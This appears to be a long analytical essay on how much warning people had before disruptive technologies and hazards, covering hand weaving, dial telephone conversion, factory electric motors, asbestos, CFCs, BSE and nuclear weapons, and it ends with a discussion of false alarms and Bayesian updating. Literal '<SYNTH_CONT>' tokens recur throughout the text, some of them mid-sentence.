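Parliament did not take up the matter seriously until the 1830s. After repeated petitions from weavers, a select committee of the House of Commons heard evidence in 1834 and 1835, but the Commons rejected a bill to set minimum piece rates through local boards. A royal commission, which sat from 1837 to 1841, offered no wage protection either and largely advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. This advice came too late for many weavers. A boy of ten in 1815 could have benefited from it, but by 1841 he was thirty-six and might have spent twenty years at a loom.

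### Automatic telephone exchanges

Operators connected early telephone calls by plugging a wire into a switchboard to join the callers' lines. The first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. Later versions gave each telephone a dial. Turning it sent electrical pulses to switches at the exchange, which connected the call.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, explain why the invention gave little indication of when operators would lose their jobs. AT&T, which dominated American telephony, began experimenting with automatic equipment in 1902 and found that operators still compared well on cost and performance. For about 25 years, only a handful of independent companies adopted the system. The growth of the network changed this. Every new subscriber adds as many possible connections as there are existing subscribers, so in a big city the operators'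 task grew faster than the number of telephones.

In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended automatic switching for large cities and projected that it would cut the number of operators there by up to 80%. This was a much stronger signal than the exchange at La Porte because it came from the company that would replace the operators, but the document was internal, so operators and their families had to rely on local notice. The switch itself took a few minutes, but preparing an exchange took two or three years because the company needed regulators' approval and new equipment, telephones and directories. Local newspapers covered the conversions, including what would happen to the operators.

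Among the 332 cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's records that converted before the 1940 census, the average date of first conversion was early 1929, 37 years after La Porte and 12 years after AT&T's recommendation. Dial service reached 32% of the telephones in AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last exchanges did not convert until 1978. The Depression and wartime limits on copper slowed the conversion.

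In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. As many as 40% of operators left each year, so perhaps 15% of the women born around 1900 did the job at some time. The telephone industry employed 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, because the network was growing faster than AT&T could convert it. By 1940 the number had fallen to 153,000. Someone watching the national total in 1930 would have seen no sign of decline, although most of the local jobs had already gone in one city after another.

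### How Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities

Because the conversion was slow, historians can compare similar towns that switched to dial service years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924. Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

Feigenbaum and Gross collected conversion dates from AT&T's archives and from local newspapers, reviewing more than 26,000 pages. They concentrated on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because such places usually converted all at once. Of these, 261 converted by 1940. Their main comparison has the form

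Y = city effect + year effect + β × D + controls

where Y is an outcome such as the share of young women in work, and D is 1 if the city has already converted and 0 if it has not. The city effect removes lasting differences between places and the year effect removes national changes. What remains, β, is the change that followed conversion over and above the change in comparable cities without it. The controls allow cities of different sizes to follow different trends, which is important because AT&T generally converted larger cities first.

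This comparison works only if the converted cities would otherwise have changed like the rest. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the two groups had followed similar trends before the conversions. They also checked whether AT&T had automated where jobs were plentiful, which would make the harm look too small. Controlling for predicted local job growth did not change the results.

City averages cannot show what happened to individual operators, and women are difficult to trace through old censuses because most changed their names when they married. To trace them, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a public genealogy website, where descendants had already linked many of the records. They followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They matched about three-quarters of them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

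### Operators in post

Ten years later, operators whose city had converted were about 8 percentage points less likely than their neighbours to still be telephone operators in the industry. Most operators would have left within ten years anyway, so this was about a third of the share who would otherwise have stayed.

The loss was worst for women who were over 25 at the start. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all, which accounts for more than half of the jobs the group lost. Operators of all ages who were still working were about 11 percentage points more likely to have changed careers. Their new occupations paid roughly 5% less than the ones they would have had without the conversion. Operators from converted cities were also more likely to have moved away.

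In a government survey from the time, 18 of 78 displaced operators in two cities were working for the telephone company again after a year, some of them in other cities, and 33 had jobs in other industries. The other 27, more than a third, had neither kind of job. Many of the women who found work had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find jobs for the operators, so the notice was of some use.

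### The young women who came later

After a conversion, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% almost immediately. This removed nearly 2% of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in the city. In *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a brief on their earlier work, Feigenbaum and Gross write that people in the 1920s and 1930s feared these openings had gone for good. In one sense they had, but the share of young women in work did not measurably change (the estimate is a rise of 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43). Nor did more young women stay in school or marry.

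With a standard error of that size, some harm is still possible. The lost operator jobs equaled 0.66% of the number of young women in these cities, working or not. Feigenbaum and Gross say they can reject an employment loss this large only at slightly above the 10% significance level. The evidence for full recovery is therefore suggestive, and stronger when combined with the evidence on what the women did instead.

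Among those who worked, the share in telephone operation fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in typing and secretarial jobs rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Women aged 21 to 25 moved into both kinds of work, but those aged 16 to 20 mostly went into restaurants, which paid less. New entrants still found work, but average occupational pay for the younger group fell by about 2%.

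Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations for the recovery. The telephone industry did not create other jobs for young women. Cheaper or faster calls cannot have stimulated business, since rates usually went up after a conversion and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. The young women did not push other groups out of their jobs. Wages showed no clear fall, although the data could not rule out a 10% fall.

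The remaining explanation is that employers found new uses for the same kind of worker. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor's practice, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes. Young women who would have qualified for the switchboard had a good education, legible handwriting and quick arithmetic, which also suited them to office work. They had not yet spent years learning a skill that only a telephone company would pay for.

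This depended on local conditions. Employment did fall after conversions in the cities hit hardest early in the Great Depression. Losses also seem to have outweighed recovery in manufacturing cities, where most employers wanted men. Advance notice of the same machine helped workers less where no one else was hiring.

### Factory electrification

The electric motor is included here more for its timing than for the workers it displaced. It replaced steam engines and leather belts, and no single occupation bore the job losses as weavers and telephone operators did. Because of its long delays, it has since become a popular model for the spread of AI.

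*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam engine or water wheel once drove an entire factory. The engine or wheel turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts ran all day, even when few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. According to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), electricity lit 3% of American homes by 1899 and supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half. Devine puts electricity's share of factory drive at 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. A logistic curve through the 1899 and 1929 factory shares has a takeover time (the time to go from 10% to 90%) of about thirty years.

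The effect on productivity took longer still, because factory owners at first put a motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. From the 1890s some gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel for power made up at most about 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then place machines in the order the work passed through them. With the shafts gone, overhead cranes could move heavy parts around the building, and roofs could be lighter because they carried less weight. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce.

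Crocker's summary is probably the first signal from which a careful reader could have predicted the effect on labour. If a factory can make a quarter more with the same workers, it can also make the same amount with a fifth fewer. Engineers and equipment salesmen understood the gains well. In 1904 one engineer said he was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. He correctly predicted the change but expected it far too soon, since other engineers were still defending group drive in 1926.

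David attributes the wait to existing factories that were still serviceable. An owner with a sound steam-powered building had to rebuild to gain from a new layout, and it often paid to wait until the old plant wore out. Giving each machine its own motor also required five to seven times the total capacity of one motor driving the same machines as a group. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that kept its line shafts until 1962.

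In Devine's figures, American manufacturing output rose by 64% between 1919 and 1929 while hours of work fell by 5%. At 1919 productivity, manufacturers would have needed 72% more hours than they used to produce the 1929 output. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge to the new kind of factory built around electric power. Productivity growth sped up in nearly every major branch of manufacturing, which is consistent with a shared cause but does not prove that motors were responsible for all of the surge.

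Whether this was a disruption is debatable. A 5% fall in hours over a decade is modest, and the figures do not follow individual workers, so they cannot show how many people lost their trade. Productivity statistics showed little sign of the gains before the 1920s, though an engineer could have predicted them twenty years earlier from a few well-run plants.

### Whether long notice protects new entrants

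The telephone case suggests that long notice protects people who have not yet entered a trade better than people already in it, probably because those already in it need longer to respond. A girl of fifteen who hears that the exchange will convert in two years can look for an office job when she leaves school. An operator of thirty-five who hears the same news has to give up her seniority and start again, which may take her five years.

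Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities with and without conversions, however, so they did not directly test whether the length of notice mattered. The later cohorts would have had to look elsewhere even without warning, because the telephone company had stopped hiring most of them. They had to do so before they had invested anything in the job.

In weaving, the vacancies didn't disappear, and young people kept filling them. They had at least twenty years to notice the power loom, longer than most operators had after AT&T's recommendation. A weaver's son could always start work for lower pay, but each year at the loom made him more like the older weavers, whose skill was losing its value. Long notice did not protect these new entrants, and many of them became incumbents during the slow decline.

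The claim therefore holds only if newcomers get a sign that is hard to misread, such as a refusal to hire, that a trade is closing, and if employers elsewhere want them. Offices and restaurants offered other jobs in most American cities, but not in the places where the Depression hit hardest. Weavers had fewer alternatives because spinning machines had already removed much of the other textile work that families did at home.

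Gradual conversion from city to city also helped existing operators, because some who were displaced found work at exchanges in other cities. If AT&T had converted every exchange in 1924, displaced operators in Lawrence could not have sought work in Lowell. Demand for operators who handled long-distance and emergency calls never disappeared.

| | Power loom | Telephone exchange | Factory electric motor |
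|---|---|---|---|
| First recognisable signal | Weak: Cartwright's patent, 1785. Strong: Horrocks's commercial loom, 1803 | Weak: first automatic exchange, 1892. Strong: AT&T's recommendation, 1917 | Weak: first factory use, about 1883. Strong: reports of 20–30% more output, 1901 |
| Who read it then | Inventors and manufacturers; weavers saw falling prices with several possible causes | AT&T's engineers; later, readers of local newspapers | Engineers, equipment salesmen and some factory owners |
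| Date and size of disruption | Earnings collapsed in the 1820s; about 240,000 hand weavers in 1830 fell to 43,000 in 1850 | City by city, on average in 1929; young operators fell by 50–80% after conversion | 1919–1929; hours fell 5% while output rose 64%, with no count of workers displaced |
| Warning time | About 20 years from the strong signal, 40 from the weak one | On average 12 years from the strong signal, 37 from the weak one; local notice was much shorter | About 18 years from the strong signal to the start of the surge, 36 from the weak one |
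| What people did with it | Relief kept many at the loom; Parliament inquired in the 1830s and refused to protect wages | AT&T planned each conversion and sought jobs for some operators; new entrants went into offices and restaurants | Owners redesigned new factories and often left old ones alone |

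## Technologies that caused harm: asbestos, CFCs, cattle feed and nuclear weapons

A telephone operator lost her job on the day her exchange switched to dial service, but harm to health can appear decades after its cause. Someone who breathed in asbestos dust in 1960 might not fall ill until 2000, when nothing could undo the exposure. A warning about such a harm is usable only if it comes early enough for people to act before the exposure, long before the illness appears.

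The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects many such cases. The agency, an EU body, asked specialists on each hazard to date the early warnings and explain how people used or ignored them. *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that compares the cases, reports that effective action usually came many years or decades after the warning, and in some cases more than a century after. In the second volume (2013), Grassl and Metz's *Climate change* dates the first credible warning about carbon dioxide from fossil fuels to 1897.

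The collection shows how long people took to respond to warnings that were right. It cannot be used to estimate how often early warnings are right, because nearly all of the hazards in it turned out to be real. The agency examined that question in a separate study of false alarms. The choice of the decisive measure in the table is partly a matter of judgement.

| Hazard | First credible warning | First official restriction | Decisive restriction | Years from warning to each |
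|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898, a factory inspector's report | 1931, dust rules for some factory work | 1999, ban on all forms | 33 and 101 |
| CFCs | 1974, the ozone hypothesis | 1978, US ban in spray cans | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 4 and 13 |
| BSE (mad cow disease) in Britain | 1986, first recognised cases | 1988, ban on the suspect feed for cattle | 1996, removal of older cattle from human food | 2 and 10 |

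### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Mining began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it, according to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found jagged particles like broken glass. Deane wanted stronger evidence from statistics comparing death rates, but wrote that inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them for a single factory.

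A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a man of 33 who had spent ten years in an asbestos factory's carding room, where machines combed the fibres. The man said ten people had been working there when he arrived and he was the only one still alive. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry in 1906. He added that the disease had become less likely because factories now took more care over dust. Nobody checked the man's story or examined the surviving workers, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

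In the same year, a French factory inspector, Denis Auribault, reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles. In a later account of the report, Greenberg adds that the factory had switched from cotton only five years earlier. Auribault recommended containing the dust, extracting it with fans and giving workers respirators, but the French authorities largely ignored him.

Insurers reacted sooner, and by 1918 American and Canadian companies had seen enough to refuse to insure asbestos workers. An insurer doesn't need to prove that dust causes disease, because it loses money on a bad risk whatever the cause. British factory officials examined the question in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action, but nobody had done the surveys that could have provided that evidence.

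Dr Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, finally examined 363 asbestos workers for a 1930 report. A quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Nobody with less than four years in the job had it, but 66% of those with twenty years or more did. These figures were probably too low, since Merewether and Price saw only people still well enough to work. Workers often judged the danger by those who had stayed healthy. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, they pointed to the healthy pensioners at the annual party as proof that the dust was harmless.

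Parliament's asbestos dust rules of 1931 were the first in the world, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. The rules covered only parts of manufacturing, which left out the insulation workers who cut and fitted asbestos.

Evidence that asbestos caused cancer then came in stages. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that workers with at least twenty years of exposure at a Rochdale factory had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to stop him from publishing. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the membranes around the lungs and abdominal organs. All but two of the patients had earlier contact with asbestos, some as children who had played on waste dumps. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease.

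Lung cancer from asbestos takes 20 to 25 years to appear, and mesothelioma about 40. Nobody could tell before the 1950s whether the 1931 rules prevented lung cancer, or before about 1970 whether they prevented mesothelioma. By then factories had reduced the dust again, and their owners could reply that the new figures came from conditions that no longer existed. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray's 1906 remark was an early example of the argument, which defenders of asbestos kept making for the rest of the century.

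Growth in use made the problem worse. *The Asbestos War*, a history by the campaign group International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, puts the rise in world output between 1900 and the Second World War at 2,000%. At a steady rate, output would have doubled about every nine years. A lung cancer that appeared in 1939, twenty years after exposure, would date from a time when the world used about a fifth as much asbestos. The gap is wider when growth is faster. If use doubles every two years, a harm that takes ten years to appear comes from a time when use was a thirty-second of its current level. World asbestos output peaked in 1975, 77 years after Deane's report.

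Asbestos was also useful for insulating boilers and slowing fires, and in 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. Gee and Greenberg reply that substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, and that many American oil refineries had used mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s. Asbestos remained cheap because workers, their families and the health service bore most of the cost of the disease.

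A study commissioned by the campaign group Greenpeace, which Gee and Greenberg cite, estimated that a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. The exact number deserves some caution because a campaign group commissioned the study. Because mesothelioma has a latency of 40 years, a ban in 1965 would have prevented few cases before about 2005. A minister who imposed it would have faced the costs immediately and probably not lived to see most of the benefit.

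### CFCs

With CFCs, the theory of the harm came before anyone had observed it. These gases are very inert, which made them seem safe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland showed that this same property let them reach the ozone layer. NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, published by the US government's atmospheric agency, explains the mechanism. Air currents carry the gases into the stratosphere, where high-energy light breaks off free chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in a loop, of which the simplest version is

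Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can react again, so a little chlorine can destroy a lot of ozone. Some CFCs survive in the air for more than a century, so the damage continues long after production stops.

Before 1974 nobody had thought that CFCs might damage the ozone layer, so nobody could have estimated the probability. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* classes such cases as ignorance, as distinct from uncertainty, where people know the possible harm but not its likelihood. The agency's editors argue that the chemicals' novelty, persistence and tendency to spread everywhere could have served as warnings from the start. Those properties were a reason for caution, but they did not point to the ozone layer.

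The first response was fast. The United States banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans in 1978, and the European Community agreed voluntary limits on production in 1979, according to the University of Leicester's chronology *Ozone and CFC's*. A conference adopted a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer with 21 agreed actions, according to proceedings published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 1979). In 1981 UNEP set up a group to draft a treaty.

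Progress then stalled. Spray cans were an easy target, but CFCs had other uses. Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning* recounts how estimates of future ozone loss rose and fell as scientists refined their models, while the US Environmental Protection Agency seemed to wait and see. Confusion had already arisen in the 1970s, when Rowland found a mistake in his own calculations. The US National Academy then weakened its report's conclusions so much that, according to New Statesman (2012), *The New York Times* reported a recommendation to curb aerosols while *The Washington Post* reported that scientists opposed a ban.

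The British Antarctic Survey made the decisive measurement in a project with another purpose, for which a team had been recording ozone from the ground for decades. Jonathan Shanklin, a member of the team, told Euronews (2021) that he had expected a comparison of readings to show no change and reassure people about spray cans. Instead, the team found a steep loss and published it in May 1985. A satellite programme designed to watch the ozone layer had detected major depletion earlier, but its analysts set the readings aside as suspect because the loss was larger than they believed possible.

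Twenty governments had signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before the Antarctic team's paper appeared, so the ozone hole cannot explain that treaty, although AI Impacts lists it among the results. The ozone hole may well explain the stricter measures that followed. The convention set up cooperation on research and further talks but required no cuts. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required cuts, at first of about half for the main CFCs. Joe Farman, who led the team, writes in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that ministers meeting in Brussels in March 1989 accepted that the world had to stop producing these chemicals altogether. He credited "good fortune rather than good judgement".

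People disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. Shanklin thinks the campaign succeeded because the hole was tangible, and the New Statesman article argues that public outcry achieved what careful scientific argument had not. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, points out that newspapers in the main countries carried very few stories on ozone between 1977 and 1985, when officials built much of the policy framework. A Dialogue Earth article makes the same argument and cites about 20 stories in *The New York Times* in 1982, the busiest year.

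Both sides can be right about different stages. Without public pressure, officials and scientists produced a research programme and the outline of a treaty, but no international cuts in CFCs. The ozone hole then gave negotiators a reason to agree on cuts within an existing process, which is probably why two years were enough. Molina and Rowland's earlier account of how CFCs could destroy ozone also helped. A fall in ozone over Antarctica would have puzzled scientists in 1970, but by 1985 they already had a suspected cause. Even so, the aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine came only in August and September 1987, too late to settle the question for the negotiators.

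*The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021), from the Washington environmental institute IGSD, calls the response to Molina and Rowland "immediate" and reports that countries have phased out almost 99% of ozone-depleting substances. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after their hypothesis, which is fast only compared with a case like asbestos. But the response came in time to prevent most of the harm. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts were avoided.

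### BSE and cattle feed

British feed manufacturers had long put the rendered remains of sheep and cattle into cattle feed. In 1979 a Royal Commission warned that this could spread disease and recommended minimum processing standards, but the new government withdrew the proposed rules as a burden on industry. In November 1986 the Ministry of Agriculture acknowledged the first cases of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease. It resembled scrapie, a sheep disease not known to harm people.

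Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, describe how the ministry kept its early knowledge secret. From December 1986 its scientists worked under strict confidentiality because officials feared for beef sales and exports. According to *The legacy of BSE* (2011), the public first heard of the disease in October 1987, when *The Sunday Telegraph* reported it. The Chief Medical Officer, the government's senior health adviser, learned of it in March 1988, 17 months after the ministry. Officials told him only because they wanted his support for leaving visibly sick cattle in the human food supply.

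Removing those animals would have cost about £1.5 million in compensation in 1987 and the first half of 1988. Officials recommended it in February 1988, but the minister refused. His private secretary explained that the minister wanted to know where the offsetting savings would come from and thought the measure would make exports harder. In June 1988 an outside committee under Sir Richard Southwood insisted at its first meeting that the animals be removed. The same day, the ministry announced a ban on feeding the suspect protein to cattle and sheep.

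The ban still let farmers feed the protein to pigs and poultry. Feed got mixed, and cattle kept eating contaminated material for about six years. A ban on cattle brains and other offal in human food followed in November 1989. Between mid-1988 and the end of 1989, people ate an estimated 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period but still looked healthy.

Ministers correctly told the public that there was no evidence of danger to humans, but they had arranged little of the research that could have found any. The ministry at first assumed that cows did not pass BSE to their calves, but it began to study this only in 1989, and the study eventually showed that they did. The ministry's favoured explanation was that cattle caught BSE from scrapie-infected feed, but an experiment to test whether they could began only in 1996. Nobody surveyed slaughterhouses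 for infected animals without symptoms until 1999, and that survey covered only cattle already barred from human food.

The lack of evidence that beef was harmful was no reason for confidence, because a ministry that runs no tests will find no such evidence even if beef is deadly. In May 1990 the government's advisers said it would not be justified to claim that there was no risk. A month later the agriculture minister told Parliament there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe".

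Some warning signs did emerge. From 1990 domestic cats began to catch BSE from food. Cats do not catch scrapie, the sheep disease, so this was good evidence that BSE behaved differently. In 1995 doctors found an unusual form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a related human illness, in very young patients, and in March 1996 the government's advisers concluded that BSE was the most probable cause. *Learning the Lessons of the BSE Crisis* reports that this form of the disease had killed 164 people in Britain by August 2009, and puts the expected net cost to the government at £3.7 billion by 2002.

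The warning came about nine years before the first human cases, which was more time than the ministry needed for either ban. But there was hardly any warning before people were exposed, because they had already eaten many infected animals by November 1986. A quicker response could still have helped the people who ate infected beef later. Times Higher Education's *'Too secret...too late'* argues that a properly enforced feed ban would have cleared the disease from British cattle before the first human case. The offal ban was also poorly enforced. In 1995 inspectors on unannounced visits found 48% of slaughterhouses breaking the rules, and a representative of the enforcers blamed the government's message that there probably wasn't a problem.

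An official inquiry found in October 2000 that ministers had not deliberately lied, but that their campaign of reassurance was a mistake, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says*. The inquiry also concluded that the ministry had not favoured farmers over consumers. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find that conclusion hard to reconcile with the inquiry's own evidence, and the private secretary's note supports their view.

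Secrecy and false confidence also made it harder to introduce new precautions. Once ministers had called beef perfectly safe, every new precaution implied that they had been wrong. In 1990, environmental health officers suggested that slaughterhouses should remove meat from the head before opening the skull, so that brain tissue would not contaminate it. The change was cheap, but officials advised against it because it would prompt questions about other tissue.

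### Whether small harms come before large ones

Waiting to learn from small harms is sensible only if they come before the large ones. The European Environment Agency found that obvious short-term effects preceded less obvious chronic ones, sometimes by many decades, in six of the hazards it compared. These were sulphur dioxide, ionising radiation, benzene, asbestos, tributyltin (used in paint for ships' hulls) and polychlorinated biphenyls, or PCBs (a family of persistent industrial chemicals). For example, researchers showed in 1897 that benzene poisons bone marrow, and doctors recorded the first skin disease from PCBs in 1899. Serious progress in limiting either came only in the 1960s and 1970s.

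BSE and CFCs did not follow the pattern. Nobody felt unwell right after eating infected beef, and CFCs did no obvious damage where people used them. The editors therefore treat acute harm as a reason to suspect chronic harm, but do not treat its absence as evidence of safety.

Even where a small harm came first and showed that a substance was dangerous, it could mislead people about how much exposure would cause the larger one. Asbestosis usually followed ten or more years of heavy dust, which suggested that less dust would be safe. But mesothelioma could follow a few months of exposure, and it also affected people who only lived near a factory. Britain's 1969 dust limit took no account of mesothelioma or lung cancer. According to the agency's editors, doctors' preoccupation with immediate effects shaped the safety standards for both asbestos and radiation.

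The clearest early sign that BSE could endanger people was the appearance of a similar disease in cats in 1990, five years before the first human cases. Recognizing the warning required treating disease in cats as evidence about people.

### Nuclear weapons

As with the ozone hole, scientists knew about nuclear weapons in principle before any existed. The knowledge was public at first and later became secret. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium, and they published the result in January 1939. In February, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the process in *Nature* and named it fission. That spring, a group in Paris reported that each splitting atom releases more neutrons, so a chain reaction might be possible. Any physicist who read the journals could now see why a bomb might work.

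The physicist Leo Szilard had asked colleagues to keep such results to themselves, but the Paris group declined. A review in January 1940 counted nearly a hundred papers on fission from the year after its discovery. Publication then stopped, as American physicists set up a committee during 1940 to hold back articles of military value and wartime secrecy covered the British work. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, had calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of the rare form of uranium. This was a far stronger signal than the discovery of fission, because it turned a remote possibility into an engineering project, but only a small group in the British government saw it.

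In 1940, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself, and he was puzzled that nobody abroad responded. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh. He found no new work on fission, even from the field's leading physicists. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April.

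The missing papers were evidence because the field had been so busy, but only someone who knew the subject well would have noticed their absence. They were not conclusive, since physicists would also have stopped publishing if they had all left to work on radar. The effect of Flyorov's letter is also hard to judge, because Soviet spies in Britain had been sending reports on the bomb since the autumn of 1941. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, more than seven years after the letter.

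The United States kept even the most informative events secret. It did not announce the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. When the flash of the first test bomb lit up New Mexico in July 1945, the military told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. The United States dropped a bomb on Hiroshima three weeks later, six years and eight months after the discovery of fission in Berlin. Japan had capable nuclear physicists, but a group of them had concluded in 1943 that not even the United States was likely to build a bomb in time for the war.

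That interval was short compared with the century that asbestos took. The bigger problem for people outside the project was that their warning signs were strongest in 1939, when the danger was still speculative, and faded as the danger grew. They also had no smaller public disaster to learn from, since the first use in war destroyed a city. Secrecy can therefore remove usable warning even when several years remain, unless outsiders know what information to expect and notice when it stops appearing.

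### Trigger events

In several of these cases, officials had good evidence for years and acted after something shocking happened in public. In Britain, a government inquiry recommended tighter asbestos limits in 1979, 19 years after the South African study. In 1982 a television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked at an asbestos plant for a few months. Doll criticised the programme as unscientific and emotional, and it added little to what specialists knew. The government responded to the programme by carrying out the inquiry's recommendations and then lowering the limits further.

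An event can trigger restrictions on a technology that it didn't involve. AI Impacts rates each event on its list by how relevant it was to the risk that campaigners wanted to address. It rates the ozone hole "high". It rates mad cow disease "low" for genetically modified crops, since the disease came from feeding animal remains to cattle. Yet opposition to modified crops rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, supermarkets removed the products, and national bans led to a de facto EU moratorium. A plausible explanation is that people who had heard officials vouch for beef were less inclined to believe them about an unfamiliar food.

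The amount of harm doesn't predict the response any better. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did too little harm to measure, yet American companies began no new nuclear plants for decades. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and the hypothesis that it escaped from a laboratory led to some efforts to ban risky virus research. At the end of 2023, AI Impacts reported that policy had not changed significantly as a result.

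These comparisons are only suggestive. AI Impacts warns that it did not read all of its sources thoroughly, and a policy that follows an event may have other causes. Before Three Mile Island, for example, American regulators had been tightening nuclear safety rules and companies had already cancelled many planned plants. The list also leaves out shocking events that people soon forgot, so it probably overstates how often a shock leads to action.

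A trigger event can shorten the time governments take to decide, but they can't count on one happening before the harm. It helps most when they have already prepared a response. In 1985 the ozone negotiators had a convention and a research programme, and they already suspected CFCs. When the first human cases of BSE forced the British government to act in 1996, the experiment on scrapie-infected feed was only just beginning.

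## Telling a true warning from a false alarm at the time

Nearly every warning described so far turned out to be right, partly because histories of disaster leave out the false ones. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, reports that the editors of the European Environment Agency's first collection asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. People who hear a warning at the time have to judge it before they know the outcome.

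### The prosecutor's fallacy

In 1968 California's Supreme Court reversed a conviction that relied on a probability calculation. A mathematics instructor had testified that a randomly chosen person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the description of the culprit, and the defendant matched it. But in a large enough population a few innocent people will match too, so the chance that a matching person is innocent is not tiny, even if very few innocent people match. Lawyers call confusing these two probabilities the prosecutor's fallacy.

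Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how the same mistake can arise when researchers test warning signals on past collapses. They simulated an animal population with random births and deaths. In their example, the population hovered around 500 and died out if it fell below about 250. They kept conditions constant, so the population never approached a tipping point and a warning indicator had nothing to detect.

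In some runs, a series of chance losses pushed the population below the threshold anyway. Boettiger and Hastings selected 266 of these runs, cut each one off just before the collapse, and calculated variance and autocorrelation, the two usual signs of a system losing its stability. Both tended to rise, and more strongly than in a random sample of all the runs. A population that falls this far by chance has to fall quickly, because it tends to recover from each loss. Its last readings are therefore unusually far from the average and unusually similar to one another, which raises both variance and autocorrelation.

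Boettiger and Hastings do not count these as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still being pulled back towards safety when the forecast was made and was unlikely to die out. A forecaster who raised the alarm at every such pattern would often be wrong. They had better results when they fitted an equation for a population approaching a tipping point. This gave no false warnings in the 266 runs, though they do not claim that it never would. In a follow-up paper, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they repeat that a shift due to chance alone can leave a record that looks like a warning.

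Experiments avoid the bias of studying only collapses because the researcher also sees the runs that did not collapse. Historians cannot rerun the history of weaving, but they can look at technologies that did little harm and check whether people warned about those too.

### How much a warning should change one's mind

Suppose that 10% of new technologies cause a disruption. Warnings come before 90% of the disruptive ones, but people also issue warnings about 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 technologies, this gives:

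| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No disruption | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

Of the 360 technologies with a warning, 90 cause a disruption, which is 25%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(disruption | warning) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.25

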